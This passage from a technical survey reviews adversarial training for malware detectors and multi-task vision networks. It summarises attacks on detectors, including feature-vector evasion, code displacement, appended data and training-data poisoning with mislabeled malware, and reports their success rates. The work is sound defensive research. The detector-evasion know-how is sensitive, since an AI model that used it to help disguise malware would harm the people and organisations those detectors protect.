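Here m is the number of features, and ∧ compares the two vectors position by position, giving 1 only where both are 1. Each training batch combines the adversarial loss on malware with the ordinary loss on harmless programs, whose authors have no reason to disguise them. A program with a features already present has 2^(m − a) possible versions. With 22,761 possible Windows system calls, nobody can try them all, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested four ways of searching with gradients, each with 50 steps:

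- dFGSM takes small steps through fractional values, then rounds every feature using one fixed threshold.
- rFGSM takes the same steps but draws a random threshold for each feature, so that a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.
- BGA stays on whole values. At each step, it adds every feature whose gradient is at least the length of the whole gradient divided by √m.
- BCA adds only the feature with the largest gradient at each step.

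All four methods restore any original feature that the search has removed. BGA and BCA keep the vector with the highest loss among those they visit, while the other two keep the rounded result only if its loss is higher than the original vector's.

The experiments used 38,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and a network with three hidden layers. The table shows the percentage of malicious test programs that evaded each network. The last column shows results for an older attack by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "harmless" output instead of its loss.

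| Training (Al-Dujaili and colleagues) | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

Each network resists the attack it was trained on, but most fail badly against at least one other. Training with rFGSM, which uses random rounding, gives by far the best protection, probably because it produces more varied examples. It covered about four times as many distinct malware vectors as ordinary training, while training with BCA covered hardly more than ordinary training. However, the Grosse attack, which an attacker would choose, still gets 35% of the malware past the best network.

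Training with rFGSM lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.3%, but it changed the kinds of errors the network made. The network missed less malware, but it wrongly flagged 11.8% of harmless programs, up from 8.2%. This change in errors could matter more to users than the small drop in accuracy.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered only the feature vectors and did not build the corresponding programs, so some of their adversarial examples may not match any program that could exist.

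### Better rounding, weaker defences

Rounding can make a test attack look ineffective, as it did in the example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) presents a new rounding method for attacks on Android detectors. The method sorts the features by how far the gradient attack moved them, then switches them one at a time until the classifier labels the app harmless. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes many small fractional changes, it succeeded 68.4% of the time against an rFGSM-trained network, compared with 26.1% for the best older rounding method. Against an undefended network, it always succeeded, while the older methods succeeded 49.5% of the time.

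They also built an attack called σ-binary, which minimises the number of changed features directly. A plain count has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. Each term is close to 0 for a tiny change and close to 1 for a large one, so the sum approximates the count but still has a gradient.

The tests used 23,196 apps and up to 10,000 attack steps. MaxMA and PAD-SMA both train on a mixture of attacks, and PAD-SMA adds a second network to detect manipulated inputs.

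| Success with no limit on changes (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi) | Best other attack | σ-binary |
|---|---|---|
| rFGSM training | 89.2% | 99.5% |
| MaxMA training | 92.6% | 96.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 79.9% | 94.6% |

In earlier tests, PAD-SMA's accuracy stayed above 83% against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on changes. The σ-binary attack evaded it 36.3% of the time by changing fewer than ten features, and 89.8% of the time by changing up to 50. Defences that added a second network without adversarial training failed more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes.

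Adversarial training therefore makes the attacker change more features, but it does not stop a determined attacker. How hard it is to make 50 changes depends on the attacker's tools. The code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues typically added more than 50 features to evade Sec-SVM. But σ-binary works on feature vectors, and some of its successes may not correspond to any working app, so a real attacker may succeed less often than these rates imply.

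### Do infeasible examples protect against feasible attacks?

Adversarial examples that break the rules of the problem space are far quicker to make. Developers could ignore feasibility during training if these examples made a classifier resistant to real attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this on three tasks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* and found a different result for each.

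The text experiments used a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, tweets and news. The feasible attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, so "poorly" might become "faintly". The infeasible one, DeepWordBug, swaps letters and produces obvious typos. A spelling checker removed 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's.

The second task was to detect network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. Features such as packet count and byte count depend on each other. The FENCE attack preserves these relations, but none of the examples from ordinary PGD did.

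For Windows malware, the feasible attack was AIMED, which edits the program file at random, keeps the most promising versions and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. The classifier was a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that used 24,222 features.

| Accuracy under the feasible attack (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Undefended | Trained on infeasible examples | Trained on feasible examples |
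|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on infeasible examples gave partial protection for text, full protection for botnets and almost none for malware. Making more of them didn't help. With four times as much adversarial text, the language model was still less robust than the one trained with TextFooler, and raising the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

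Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the directions in which the attacks move an example. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.9 for text and between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for malware. On the Neris botnet data, PGD's changes broke the rules of network traffic but exploited the same weakness as FENCE's. Both attacks made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443.

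The malware result is harder to interpret because the attacks also differed in size. AIMED moved its examples about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, relative to the distance to the nearest harmless program. Because a random forest has no gradient, the team made the PGD examples on a separate neural network. They then retrained the forest once on a fixed set of examples, instead of attacking it repeatedly as it learned. Infeasible examples failed here, but larger ones made against the forest itself might have done better. A constrained attack called MoEvA2 did no better than PGD even though all its examples satisfied the known rules for the features, so satisfying those rules is evidently not enough if the attack explores the wrong features.

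The perfect botnet scores also warrant some caution. They come from a single attack, and ROC AUC, the measure used on clean traffic, shows how well the detector ranks traffic but not how many false alarms it raises at its chosen threshold. A detector could start flagging much more normal traffic and still have the same two scores.

### PDFs and features that attackers cannot remove

Attackers can delete parts of a malicious PDF as well as add to it. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack that inserts and deletes elements in the tree of objects that makes up a document, then opens the result in a sandbox to check that its malicious network activity continues. The attack showed that the detectors relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, which are easy to change and have nothing to do with malice.

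In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019), Liang Tong and colleagues suggested concentrating on conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without destroying the malicious behaviour. Training on feature-space attacks helped detectors that read a PDF's content more than it helped those that read its structure. Keeping the conserved features fixed during those attacks improved both kinds of detector.

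In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2020), Yizheng Chen and colleagues defined limits on an attacker's changes in terms of whole branches of the document tree, such as inserting or deleting one branch. They then trained a network using mathematical bounds on its output under every change within those limits. If the bound holds for a file, no attack within that limit can succeed, but the guarantee does not cover larger edits.

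### What decides the outcome on Android

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared different tasks, each with its own features and type of classifier, so they could not separate the effects of these choices. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, varied them on a single task by training more than 1,000 Android detectors. They used:

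- two collections, of about 150,000 and 323,000 apps, each with roughly 10% malware;
- two feature lists, a sparse one with 10,000 DREBIN features and a dense one called RAMDA with 379;
- a linear classifier, a decision tree and a neural network;
- two infeasible training attacks, PGD and JSMA, which typically finds less damaging examples;
- two feasible attacks, PK-Greedy, which is the code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, and EvadeDroid, which can only query the detector.

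Some detectors resist attacks fairly well before any adversarial training, so Bostani and colleagues subtract the accuracy under attack before training from the accuracy after it. To compare settings, they also divide this gain by the largest possible gain. If training raises accuracy under attack from 40% to 70%, the gain is 30 points out of a possible 60, or 50%.

The next table shows how much robust accuracy the neural network gained from training. Attacks could change at most 50 features in the sparse list and 90 in the dense one, except in the EvadeDroid row, where the limits were 80 and 50, respectively.

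| Attack used in training (Bostani and colleagues) | Sparse list, PK-Greedy | Sparse list, EvadeDroid | Dense list, PK-Greedy | Dense list, EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (infeasible) | 32.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% | 57.6% |
| JSMA (infeasible) | 59.3% | 48.4% | 47.8% | 61.0% |
| PK-Greedy (feasible) | 63.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| EvadeDroid (feasible) | 0.0% | 17.7% | 86.0% | 84.8% |

On the sparse feature list, training on feasible examples protected the network against little beyond the attack that generated them. JSMA's infeasible examples protected it much better overall. On the dense list, EvadeDroid's feasible examples clearly gave the best protection against both attacks. Feasibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an example to be useful in training.

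Protection seems to depend on whether training alters the same features as the later attack. Bostani and colleagues plotted how often each feature changed in training and in attacks, and found strong overlap in the cases where protection transferred well. This agrees with the port 443 result for botnets. Overlap may also explain why the dense list is easier to defend, since training and attacks are more likely to change the same features when there are only 379 to choose from.

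How much adversarial training lowers clean performance depends largely on the type of classifier. On the sparse list, PGD training lowered the linear classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, from 86.1 to 72.6. The neural network's score rose slightly, from 88.9 to 89.7. On the dense list, the linear classifier's score fell from 71.3 to 51.8 with PGD but only to 70.9 with PK-Greedy. Training on feasible examples rarely harms clean performance, probably because it doesn't push the classifier to flag regions that only harmless apps can occupy.

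Two other results go against common advice. Training with a stronger attack was not reliably better, since training with the weaker JSMA attack beat training with PGD in half of 240 comparisons. Raising the share of malware altered during training from 10% towards 100% often made neural networks more robust, with little loss of performance on clean apps. Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit from using more infeasible examples.

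Individual results from this study can be misleading. A decision tree's robust accuracy on the dense list fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the training limit rose from 50 to 55 changed features, then rose to 49.2% at 60. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random numbers instead of repeating each run, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

They also found that EvadeDroid, which works without access to the networks' weights, often did more damage to PGD-trained networks than PK-Greedy, which has full knowledge of the detector. This is because EvadeDroid can make different edits. Robustness to one feasible attack is therefore little evidence of robustness to another that uses a different set of edits.

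Adversarial training with feasible attacks remains slow. PGD and JSMA take at most 0.09 seconds per example, while the feasible attacks take more than 200 seconds if they edit real apps. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by working out in advance which features each edit would change, then applying those changes to the feature vectors. Even so, training a neural network with PK-Greedy could take around 15 hours per pass over the data.

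## Malware classifiers that read Windows program files

Some Windows malware classifiers read the program file itself instead of a list of features extracted from it. MalConv, a widely studied example, reads up to two megabytes of a file as a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 possible values. It turns each byte into eight learned numbers and passes them through a convolutional network, so nobody has to choose the features in advance.

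Other classifiers read a report of the program's behaviour. A sandbox, an isolated and closely monitored computer, runs the program for a few minutes and records the files it opens, the system settings it changes and the commands it issues. Such reports help when malware authors have packed a program, compressing or encrypting its code so that the file reveals little until it runs. But sandboxes are slow, and some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects one.

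A Windows program file starts with headers that describe it, followed by sections of code and data. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) explains that the format has gaps and redundant parts that an attacker can change without stopping the program from working. Attackers can put data in unused space or add whole sections that never run. They can also alter the code itself, for example by replacing an instruction to add 24 with one to subtract −24, or by moving a block of instructions elsewhere in the file. To mislead a classifier that analyses behaviour, they can make the program perform extra, harmless actions.

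### Why a small distance does not describe these changes

For program files, researchers restrict the kinds of change an attacker can make and sometimes how much the file may grow, typically by 1% to 5%. Limiting how far each value may move works for images because neighbouring brightness levels look the same, but an altered program does not need to look like the original to a person, and neighbouring byte values can have opposite meanings. On Intel processors, the byte 116 can mean "jump if the two values are equal" and 117 "jump if they differ", so a small distance limit would allow a change that reverses the program's logic. It would also forbid adding a megabyte of unused data, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

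Training examples for these classifiers are slow to produce. As with feature lists, the gradient alone does not show how to edit the code. An attack that edits working code has to disassemble the program, generate replacement code for each function that does the same job, and keep the replacements that push the classifier towards a mistake. One such attack originally took an average of 4,424 seconds (about 74 minutes) per file.

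### What a false alarm costs

A classifier gives each file a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Suppose a company scans a million harmless files and 100 malicious ones in a day. A detector that catches 96% of malware and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files raises 96 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, each of which could block a program that someone needs.

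Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate first and then report the share of malware detected. EMBER is a common set of features extracted from program files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) cites figures for the original EMBER model, which detects more than 98% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate but only about 93% at 0.1%.

A defence can do damage that overall accuracy doesn't show. If adversarial training raises the scores of even a few harmless programs, the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare, and more unaltered malware then scores below it. A higher threshold also helps attackers, who no longer have to lower a program's score as far. One earlier defence hid a random quarter of a program's executable bytes from MalConv. It cut the success rate of a strong attack from 86% to 65%, but it also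 cut detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 56% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Making altered programs fast enough

That test of random masking comes from Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), who made adversarial training on working program files practical in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. They used three attacks:

- The replacement attack (IPR) swaps instructions for equivalent ones, reorders them where the order does not matter, or changes which registers they use.
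- The displacement attack (Disp) moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- The appending attack (Kreuk) adds data to the end of the file.

All three use the classifier's gradient to choose the changes most likely to mislead it.

The data consisted of 278,316 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. A program counted as malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Leaving out the doubtful cases in between probably makes detection rates look better than they would be in practice.

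One pass over the training data required 55,000 batches with four altered programs each. At 4,424 seconds per program, a single worker would have needed 31 years. Lucas and colleagues reduced this in three ways. They stopped each attack after one to ten rounds instead of 200, since the first few rounds have most of the effect. They removed bottlenecks in the code, which cut five rounds of the replacement attack from 2,116 seconds to 132. They also spread the work over more than 140 workers on 13 servers, which at 132 seconds per program could process all 220,000 programs in about two and a half days. In practice, a pass took between one and ten days.

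They started from an ordinarily trained MalConv network and retrained it on batches of four original and four altered programs. Half-clean batches like these had given segmentation networks no protection. They then attacked each retrained network with full access to its weights, running up to 200 rounds on 100 malicious programs that were not in its training data. An attack succeeded if the program's score fell below the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

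### Random changes, cheaper attacks and transfer

Training on the same kinds of change applied at random, as in ordinary data augmentation, helped little. It lowered the success rate of the displacement attack from 90% to 78%, while training on changes guided by the gradient lowered it to 13%. For the appending attack, random changes lowered the success rate from 84% to 79%, and guided changes lowered it to 30%. Random instruction replacements gave no protection. Guided displacement and appending took at most 20% longer than the random versions, and guided replacement was faster than random replacement.

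Training on weak versions of an attack, however, made the network much more resistant to strong ones. The table shows how the number of displacement rounds used in training affected the success of the full attack.

| Rounds per training example | Seconds per example | Success of the 200-round attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% |
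| 10 | 101 | 9% |

The best network trained with ten rounds and all three limits on file growth (1%, 3% and 5%) reduced the attack's success rate to 5%. The replacement attack's success rate fell from 26% to 6% at best.

Training the network on displacements that added 1% to the file also protected it against 5% additions almost as well as training on all three sizes did. With appended data, training on larger changes cut detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 17% and raised the attack's success rate to 94%, partly because it had become so easy to score below the detection threshold.

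Most of the robustness from displacement training came in the first 10,000 batches, which cut the attack's average success rate to 21%. The remaining 45,000 batches lowered it only to 14%, but they also restored clean detection from 89.8% to 94.8%, so the extra training was worthwhile.

Training against one attack did not always protect against others. Ten-round displacement training cut the replacement attack's success rate from 26% to 13% and the appending attack's from 84% to 55%. Replacement training gave almost no protection against displacement or appending. Lucas and colleagues suggest that displacement and appending both insert blocks of bytes chosen to have an outsized effect, and that a network can learn to give such blocks less weight.

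Training on all three attacks together protected the network well against each. It also helped against a different collection of file changes, but the network still misclassified 51% of those programs, compared with 77% for the original MalConv. The three training attacks work only on unpacked 32-bit programs that a tool can disassemble.

### Training on files that no longer run

"Free" adversarial training does not work here, because adjusting bytes by gradient would not produce a working program. Lucas and colleagues therefore also tried dropping the requirement that the altered files work. Their Greedy method found the bytes with the most influence on the classifier and gave them the most misleading values. This provided some robustness against all three attacks, but detection on unaltered files fell to 86% or lower.

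Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) improved the idea in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. Their method, GreedyBlock, puts the misleading bytes into one to five continuous blocks, much as the displacement and appending attacks do. It alters only one program per batch and randomly blanks out parts of the input and of the network's later layers so that no small group of bytes can determine the result. The next table compares the most robust network from each kind of training. Its success rates for displacement and appending are for files that could grow by 5%.

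| Training | Replacement attack | Displacement attack | Appending attack | Clean detection at 0.1% false positives | Days of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Replacement | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 |
| Appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 |
| All three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 |
| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2 |
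| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 |

An attacker who can choose any of the three attacks succeeds 17% of the time against GreedyBlock and 33% of the time against the network trained on all three. GreedyBlock also keeps the original detection rate on unmodified files and needs about a sixteenth of the computation.

The comparison somewhat favors GreedyBlock. This network was the best of 375 trained with different settings, and Lucas and colleagues picked it using the same attacks and 100 programs that produced its score. The 11 days also exclude the several months spent attacking all 375 networks. They later found that quicker measurements, such as the size of a network's gradients and its resistance to the fast appending attack, predicted robustness well enough to avoid 50% to 80% of this testing.

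GreedyBlock's success agrees with the Android results of Bostani and colleagues, in which overlap with the later attack mattered more than feasibility.

### Learning to edit behaviour reports

Gradient attacks are also hard to use on behaviour reports, which are structured text of widely varying length. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They attacked a classifier from a commercial antivirus product, which they had trained on reports from 26,200 programs, each run in a sandbox for 150 seconds without a network connection.

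At each step, the agent chooses what kind of edit to make, which of 13 categories of the report to edit, and where the new text comes from. It may make only edits that correspond to something a real program could do. It can add entries anywhere and replace most kinds of entry, but it can't delete any. If it renames a file, the new name has to appear everywhere in the report. The training loop, AutoRobust, works as follows:

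1. The agent edits malware reports until the classifier calls them harmless or it reaches a limit on the number of edits.
2. The developer adds the edited reports to the training data, labelled correctly, and retrains the classifier.
3. The agent attacks the new classifier, and the cycle repeats 15 times.
4. To measure robustness, a new agent learns from scratch to attack the final classifier on reports kept out of training.

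The agent edits the reports instead of the programs. Altering and rerunning a program for every edit would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked by hand that such edits were possible in a few programs without breaking the malware.

| Separating malware from harmless programs | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits | Clean accuracy |
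|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous. The undefended classifier often failed after as few as ten edits. Gradient-based training barely helped, probably because it used reports that no program could produce.

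The study also offers a theoretical guarantee. It defines a classifier as robust with probability p if the best possible attacker, using a fixed set of edits, succeeds with probability 1 − p. This nearly restates the meaning of robustness, and the hard part is finding the best attacker. If a trained agent fools the classifier on 2 of 100 reports, robustness on those reports is at most 98%, but a better agent might fool it on more. The 0% result therefore shows that one learning method failed to find an attack, but one may still exist. The guarantee also covers only one classifier and the listed edits, so it does not apply to an attacker who rewrites the malware's source code.

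Clean accuracy of 99.1% is not enough to show that the classifier is usable. About a third of the programs were harmless, so if every error were a false alarm, the false-positive rate would be 2.7%. The malware came from just three families, which may have made the task easier.

### Retraining once or repeatedly

Many developers would simply attack the classifier once, add the successful examples to the training data and retrain. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared this with repeated rounds in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. They call the repeated version bilevel optimisation because it nests the attacker's search inside the defender's training, as the min-max problem does.

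The attack tool, MAB-malware, learns which combinations of file changes fool a classifier. The team trained a separate random forest classifier on EMBER features for each of three malware families.

| Share of malware that evaded detection | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

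One round of adversarial training was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat. When training on DCRat was repeated, the tool produced 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds, then found none. On Strab, the few attacks that still succeeded needed about 3,100 queries on average, up from 31.

Repeating the attack is clearly worthwhile, but the near-perfect final scores rest on little data. Each family had only 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples for training, tuning and testing combined. The 1.9% for Strab appears to represent a single file, and there are too few harmless programs to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The same tool also produced the attacks for both training and testing, so the forests may have partly learned to recognise traces the tool leaves.

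Retraining on altered files also depends on correct labels. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware with the label "harmless" to a classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A developer who collects altered files from the internet and relies on an antivirus product to label them could accidentally add the same kind of mislabeled files if the product fails to detect the malware.

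### Adapting to new malware

Malware also changes when nobody is attacking a particular classifier, so developers have to update their models regularly. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) asked whether a detector built for such updates could also resist attacks. The detector, AdvDA, turns each program file into an image and extracts features with a ResNet-18. A second network is trained to predict from these features whether a program is old or new. AdvDA learns features that make this impossible, so that what it learned from old malware also applies to new malware.

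The old malware dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, the team updated the detector with 500 labelled programs from that month and tested it on the next month's malware. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in the test months had not appeared the month before.

They then hardened the detector against two attacks. The first, PGD, perturbs the image, which would correspond to changing bytes throughout the file and would almost certainly break the program. The second, MalGuise, changes the real file's control flow while keeping the program working, and uses only the detector's score. The table gives each attack's success rate and the detection rate on unaltered malware, averaged over the five months and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

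| Further training | PGD, 8/255 | MalGuise | Clean detection | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.2 |
| PGD at 2/255, old and new programs | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.9 |
| PGD at 8/255, old and new programs | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.9 |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.8 |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 |

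Training against one attack did not protect against the other. PGD training at 8/255 appears to help slightly against MalGuise, but the difference is smaller than the month-to-month variation. PGD training also lowered clean detection by up to 13 points to defend against a threat that may never arise in this form, since only MalGuise produces files that a criminal could use.

Training on altered versions of the new malware barely reduced clean detection. Altering the old malware as well lowered attack success by another two points, but it more than halved clean detection and took 24 times as long. With PGD, altering the old programs made a larger difference. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time when training altered only the new programs and 3.2% when it altered both.

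MalGuise's low success rate against the undefended detector should be interpreted with some caution. The same attack fooled MalConv more than 90% of the time, and Li and colleagues think the ResNet-18 is insensitive to small, local changes in the image. They also attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught. This made the comparison fair, but it left only the malware that was easiest to detect, because the weakest version caught less than a third of the malware.

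### Detectors with several stages

Antivirus products rarely rely on a single classifier. Ponte and colleagues built an open three-stage system modelled on what companies disclose about their products. It first compares a file with signatures of known programs, then applies a classifier to the file's features, and finally runs the program in an emulator and classifies its behaviour. None of the system's 37 versions used adversarial training, but the tests show how the rest of a system can strengthen or weaken a classifier.

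Emulation takes about eight seconds per program, so the designers wanted to avoid it. In the standard version, every program that the first two stages do not flag as malware goes to the emulator, and the average decision takes at least four seconds. Other versions stop early when the second stage is confident a program is harmless, which makes them about ten times as fast. The version that was quickest to train also trained its later stages only on programs that earlier stages had left unresolved. It still detected about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of roughly 1%.

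Under attack, the standard version was generally the most robust, and the versions trained on filtered data were the least robust. If an attacker gets the second stage to classify a file as clearly harmless, the file never reaches the third. In the quickest version, the behaviour classifier was trained on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611 and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker did not know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. The attacks targeted only the first two stages, so an attacker who could also disguise a program's behaviour would probably do better. Even failed attacks could slow the whole system down, because altered files that passed the first two stages triggered emulation.

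## Studies that compare several tasks

Most of the results so far come from studies of a single task, each with its own data, attacks and scores, so they can't show whether one task is harder to defend than another. A few studies have run the same tests on several tasks, many of them using multi-task networks. In these networks, one backbone computes features from an image, and a separate decoder for each task turns the features into an output such as a segmentation or a depth map (the distance to every point in view).

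### Whether more outputs make a network harder to attack

An attacker who targets several outputs at once must use a single perturbation, and a change that damages one output may not affect another. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*.

They define a network's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that a perturbation of size ε can cause, averaged over the dataset. If ε is tiny, the loss is almost linear in the image, and the largest change is about ε times the length of the loss gradient. With M tasks of equal weight, the loss is the mean of the M task losses, so its gradient G is the mean of the task gradients g₁ to g_M. Its average squared length is

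E‖G‖² = (1/M²) · [ Σᵢ E‖gᵢ‖² + 2 Σ_{i<j} E(gᵢ · gⱼ) ]

If the gradients of the M tasks are uncorrelated and have the same average squared length σ², the products between different tasks' gradients average to zero and E‖G‖² = σ²/M. Vulnerability is then proportional to 1/√M. Four uncorrelated tasks would halve the average damage, and 100 would cut it to a tenth.

For correlated tasks, the theorem makes vulnerability proportional to

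√( [ 1 + (2/M) · Σ_{i<j} Cov(gᵢ, gⱼ)/Cov(gᵢ, gᵢ) ] / M )

If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M). With ρ = 0.5, four tasks reduce the damage to only 79% of its original size, and adding more tasks cannot reduce it below 71%.

The proof assumes a tiny perturbation, equal task weights, and gradients that have zero mean and the same distribution. It also concerns the mean loss, and the damage summed over all tasks still grows in proportion to √M when the gradients are uncorrelated. An attacker who cares about only one task can follow that task's gradient, and the theorem gives no guarantee against this attack.

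Mao and colleagues also count each pixel of a segmentation as a task, which they think explains why segmentation networks seem inherently robust. On a Cityscapes network, accuracy under attack rose as they attacked more randomly chosen pixels, although the gains slowed as the sample included more neighbouring pixels. If the pixels of a 473 × 473 crop had uncorrelated gradients, the average damage would shrink by a factor of 473. Pixel gradients are evidently far from independent, because Halmosi and colleagues found that undefended segmentation networks withstand changes of only about a quarter of a brightness level.

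Mao and colleagues used Taskonomy, a set of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks, including segmentation, depth, edges and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). They trained a network on each of 110 pairs of a main task and an auxiliary task, then attacked only the main task with 50 steps of PGD at 4/255. The auxiliary task improved the main task's results under attack in 90 of the pairs. The average improvement was 10%, but individual results ranged from 59% better to 17% worse.

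They also combined extra tasks with adversarial training on Cityscapes. The attack in the table is Houdini, which targets mIoU directly and ran for 100 steps at 4/255.

| Segmentation mIoU on Cityscapes (Mao and colleagues) | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 48.6 | 5.0 |
| With extra tasks | 48.2–49.6 | 6.2 at best |
| Adversarial training, segmentation only | 42.0 | 17.1 |
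| Adversarial training, segmentation and depth | 43.3 | 19.5 |

Adversarial training raised performance under attack by 12 points, ten times as much as the extra tasks did. Also training the model to predict depth added another 2.4 points and recovered a little clean accuracy.

### Where the argument fails

*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test more widely, with 935 networks trained on combinations of 11 Taskonomy tasks. It confirmed that extra tasks help under ℓ2 limits. Under ℓ∞ limits, extra tasks did not reliably help, and they gave no reliable protection at budgets above 4/255. Extra tasks did more harm with larger backbones, and when the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task networks built on ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than networks trained on that task alone.

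The agreement under ℓ2 limits may partly reflect a very weak attack. Ghamizi and colleagues give the budget as 8/255 for both norms. An ℓ2 budget of 8/255, spread evenly over a 256 × 256 colour image, changes each value by less than a fiftieth of a brightness level. The theorem assumes a tiny perturbation, so it should work best at this budget.

The assumption that all tasks have similar gradients is a bigger problem. Mao and colleagues had already found that adding depth estimation made the joint gradient longer, which they put down to the large range of depth values. Ghamizi and colleagues derived a bound on how much vulnerability can rise when the attacker adds a task to the targets. With equal weights, it is

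increase ≤ ε · ( E‖g_new‖ + maxᵢ E‖gᵢ‖ )

This bound depends on the gradient of the new task and the largest gradient among the old ones, but not on the number of tasks. An upper bound cannot show that a new task does harm, so the evidence for harm has to come from experiments. Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on five tasks and attacked a growing number of them. Vulnerability often rose, mainly when they added segmentation to the targets. Similarly, Das and Chau's multi-task speech recogniser lost some of its protection whenever it used its most easily attacked output.

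Ghamizi and colleagues then tried task weights that earlier researchers had tuned for clean performance. The next table shows how much the main task's error grew under attack, relative to its clean error, so a value of 1 means the error doubled. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Growth in error (Ghamizi and colleagues) | Trained alone | One extra task, equal weights | One extra task, tuned weights |
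|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, PGD | 0.82 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.52–0.58 |
| Segmentation, APGD | 0.89 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Surface normals, PGD | 10.8 | 7.4–9.5 | 6.6–9.5 |
| Surface normals, APGD | 19.0 | 13.0–17.8 | 12.4–17.1 |
| Edges, PGD | 22.6 | 12.9–19.3 | 5.5–8.0 |
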